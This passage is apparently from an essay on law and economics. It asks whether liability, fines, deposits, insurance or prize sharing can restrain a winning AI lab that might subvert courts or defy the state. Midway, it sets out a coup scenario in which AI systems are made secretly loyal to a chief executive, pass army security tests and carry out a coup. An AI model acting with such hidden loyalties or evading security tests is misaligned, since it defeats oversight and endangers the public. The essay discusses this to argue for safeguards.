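If X is $20 billion, only inspection gets the lab to take the precaution. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the lab 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, which is less than the precaution costs. Raising the damages from $20 billion to $1 trillion makes no difference, because the lab would still spend $20 billion to avoid them. An inspector can use a much smaller fine, because the inspector is more likely to find a missing precaution than the lab is to have an accident.

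The race models call for very large awards, but Glaeser and Shleifer point out that a heavier penalty gives the defendant more reason to subvert the court. In the extended Armstrong race, damages equal to a $1.6 trillion prize would add 50 percentage points of safety when two labs are level. If the winner could escape them by spending $20 billion, they would add only about one point.

The result depends on when the lab pays for subversion. The paper describes a firm that builds up its power to resist before any accident, but the paper's formulas treat X as a cost that arises only when the firm faces a penalty. If the lab in the example had to spend the $20 billion in advance, strict liability would work for any damages between $100 billion and $1.9 trillion, because resisting would cost more than taking the precaution and paying for the remaining accidents. But if political influence comes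 with winning, a lab may not have to buy this power separately.

Larger firms have an advantage in the model because X does not grow with firm size. Spending $20 billion would take 20% of the value of a $100 billion company, but 1.25% of the value of a $1.6 trillion one. Glaeser and Shleifer interpret several reforms of the period as attempts to make subversion harder. A professional civil service made officials less dependent on political machines, and breaking up monopolies left companies with less power to use against the courts.

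In an AI race, fines for skipping a precaution can fail for the same reason as damages. By the earlier estimate, a month's delay costs a lab with a three-month lead about $32 billion if the prize is $1.6 trillion. An inspector who caught the lab half the time would have to fine it $64 billion to make it wait, and the lab could escape that fine for $20 billion. To make the lab wait, the inspector would need the power to stop it from deploying its system.

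Regulators can also be subverted. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a reply to Glaeser and Shleifer, argues that this is why neither courts nor regulators are always the better choice. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that industries sometimes capture their regulators, and conclude that if subversion is cheap enough, no rule is worth having. The published version of their paper, Glaeser and Shleifer (2003), also considers combining lawsuits with regulation.

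### Defendants who resisted

Glaeser and Shleifer draw on historians and campaigning journalists and do not test the model statistically. One of their sources, an 1894 book, describes how Standard Oil defeated claims for damages by bribing and intimidating witnesses, pressuring judges and destroying evidence. In the fight for control of the Erie Railroad, Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould each acquired judges and legislators of their own.

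A court may also limit damages without being corrupt. In 1866, a New York court held a railroad liable for only the nearest of several houses burned by a fire it had started. The judges feared a liability that "no private fortune" could meet. A modern court might be just as reluctant to bankrupt a company that hospitals, banks and the army depended on.

Even a winning developer that obeys the courts might pay much less than a jury awards, and many years later. In 1994, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages against Exxon for the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Exxon never defied a court and could have paid the full award, but it appealed until the Supreme Court cut it to $507.5 million, before interest, in 2008.

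Argentina is closer to the third kind of winner. After it defaulted on its debts in 2001, some creditors won judgments in New York that it refused to pay. One of them persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy ship in 2012, but an international tribunal ordered its release. An American court then stopped Argentina from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid the creditors with judgments. In 2016 Argentina settled with the main creditors for about 75% of what they claimed.

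After failing to seize much of Argentina's property, the creditors got their money by blocking something the country needed. Victims of an AI accident might similarly do better with a court order that cut the winner off from customers or new chips. But the pressure on Argentina took years to work, and similar pressure would not work on a lab that no longer needed anyone else.

### Whether a lead would last

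Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, uses a model of two rival economies to study whether an early lead in AI would last. The leader has better AI, uses it more widely and has more hardware. Each advantage can increase the others; for example, wider use produces data that improves the AI, and higher income pays for more hardware. Imitation and the spread of technology help the follower.

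Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. The follower caught up, or was on course to, in about 20% of the runs. The table shows how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, by length of initial head start.

| Head start | If investment adjusts slowly | If investment adjusts quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 39% | 46% |
| 6 months | 45% | 53% |
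| 12 months | 46% | 57% |
| 24 months | 58% | 62% |

These percentages depend on the assumptions Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. In 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, a lead in AI made further AI progress faster. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect evenly from a range in which 62.5% of the values are positive, which made extreme leads common. A more cautious range would have produced fewer.

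Sytsma tested policies that restrict the leader's hardware and slow its research once its income is five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs where AI progress did not speed up further progress, but in only 12% of those where it did. If the second kind of run is realistic, a remedy after a long lawsuit would probably come too late to stop the leader from pulling away.

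A company could also make its country rich without putting itself beyond the law. Sytsma says that economic dominance does not imply the power to coerce others. If an American lab made the United States far richer than its rivals, the American government would gain tax revenue and military strength too, and the lab would still be subject to American courts.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how the leaders of an AI company might go further and seize control of a state. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. In one of their scenarios:

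1. The company replaces its researchers with AI systems, so few people can see how it builds new ones.
2. Its chief executive tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on, and the systems pass the army's security tests.
4. The army deploys them in autonomous weapons, which later carry out a coup.

A company could also take over the army's existing weapons by hacking them. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

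The same abilities could help a winner that never plans a coup. AI that is very good at political strategy, propaganda and finding weaknesses in the law would make it cheaper to defeat a claim, which lowers X. A leading lab might also lobby for restrictions on its rivals or sabotage their work to extend its lead.

All this could happen quickly. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimated 40% chance that better software alone would bring as much progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research as in the previous three years. A large lawsuit would hardly have begun in that time. The estimate is speculative, but it explains why they want safeguards in place before AI can help much with a coup.

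### Remedies that apply before anyone wins

A remedy is less vulnerable to a winner's power if someone can apply it during the race. The proposals differ in who has to enforce them and when.

| Remedy | Who must enforce it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deposit | A regulator demands it and an independent custodian holds it | Before deployment |
| Certification | An independent certifier tests the system, and a regulator blocks deployment if it fails | Before deployment |
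| Compulsory insurance | A regulator checks the cover, and an insurer pays the victims | Before deployment, then after an accident |
| Prize sharing | The losing labs or a public body collect from the winner | After someone wins |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes a deposit that a custodian or a legally separate company would hold in advance, so nobody would have to find the winner's assets. The oil producers' bonds in Texas worked in a similar way. But the deposit would have to be very large. If certification takes three months, a lab that skips it gains a three-month head start. By the earlier estimate from Gan's figures, this raises its chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to 55.6%. If the prize is $1.6 trillion, the increase is worth about $90 billion, and a smaller deposit would not stop a lab that cared only about money. Anthropic had $131 billion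 on hand in October, so it could post $90 billion, but doing so would tie up most of its cash.

The deposit requirement also needs to cover important internal uses as well as public launches, and the certifier would need access to information inside the lab to know about internal uses.

That kind of monitoring can make a race safer or more dangerous. Tan argues that a leader can take its time if it knows its rival is far from ready. But a laggard that learns the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize sharing, so that the laggard has less to fear from losing.

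Insurance could pay the victims even if no one can collect from the winner. An insurer cannot refuse to pay merely because the winner has become powerful. But ordinary liability insurance pays only if the insured company is liable, so if the winner subverted the court, the victims might get nothing from the insurer either. A policy that paid after a defined event, such as a cyberattack above a certain size, would avoid this problem. Some catastrophe bonds for cyber risks already use triggers of this kind. Even then, requiring insurance works only if a regulator can stop an uninsured lab from deploying.

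Prize sharing is the hardest remedy to enforce because payment is due only after the race is won. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* acknowledges that a winner might gain enough power to disrupt legal proceedings and break its pledge. In its model, labs rarely want to withdraw from the agreement when they learn how capable their rivals are, and joining is most attractive when the race is most dangerous. These results apply to labs that are still competing, and they don't show that a lab would pay after winning, when sharing could no longer make its own race safer.

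Labs could exchange shares during the race instead, so that the losers would already own part of the winner. But competition law might forbid the exchange, and shareholders also rely on courts to protect their rights. A pledge or a shareholding can therefore bind a winner that is still subject to the courts, but it gives little protection against one that can defy the state.

### What the state still controls

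A lab that planned to defy the state would still be running its systems in buildings that the police can enter. Davidson and colleagues mention a plan for 20 data centres costing $500 billion. Nobody could hide or quickly move facilities of that size. They need electricity from the grid and a steady supply of new chips, and the state can freeze the bank accounts of the people who run them or send those people to prison. A government that acted early enough could shut a lab down without collecting any damages.

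Employees are another check, because leaders who want to seize power have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse or tell others. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI workers could remove this check, first in the lab and then in the army. Physical control is therefore less reassuring if the government has already handed its weapons or computer security over to the lab's systems.

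A government may also hesitate to use its control. If its ministries and armed forces all rely on one lab, switching off that lab's data centres would hurt the government. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would make a shutdown less harmful and the threat of one more believable. Strong rivals could also help in court. Glaeser and Shleifer note that when both sides can afford to subvert a judge, as in the Erie fight, the price of a favourable decision rises with what is at stake.

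A lab also can't know in advance that winning will let it escape liability, and a moderate chance of escape removes little deterrence. If the lab sees a 20% chance that winning would let it avoid paying damages, its expected liability falls by a fifth, and raising damages by a quarter would restore it. If it sees a 90% chance, damages would have to be ten times as high, and an award that large would give the lab more reason to resist.

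To escape a judgment, the lab would also have to be powerful enough to defy the state just after its system had caused a disaster. If the disaster happened because the lab lost control of the system, the lab might not be able to use it for protection. Escape is more plausible if the lab still controls the system after the harm, for example when criminals misuse its model or when the lab itself harms others on the way to winning.
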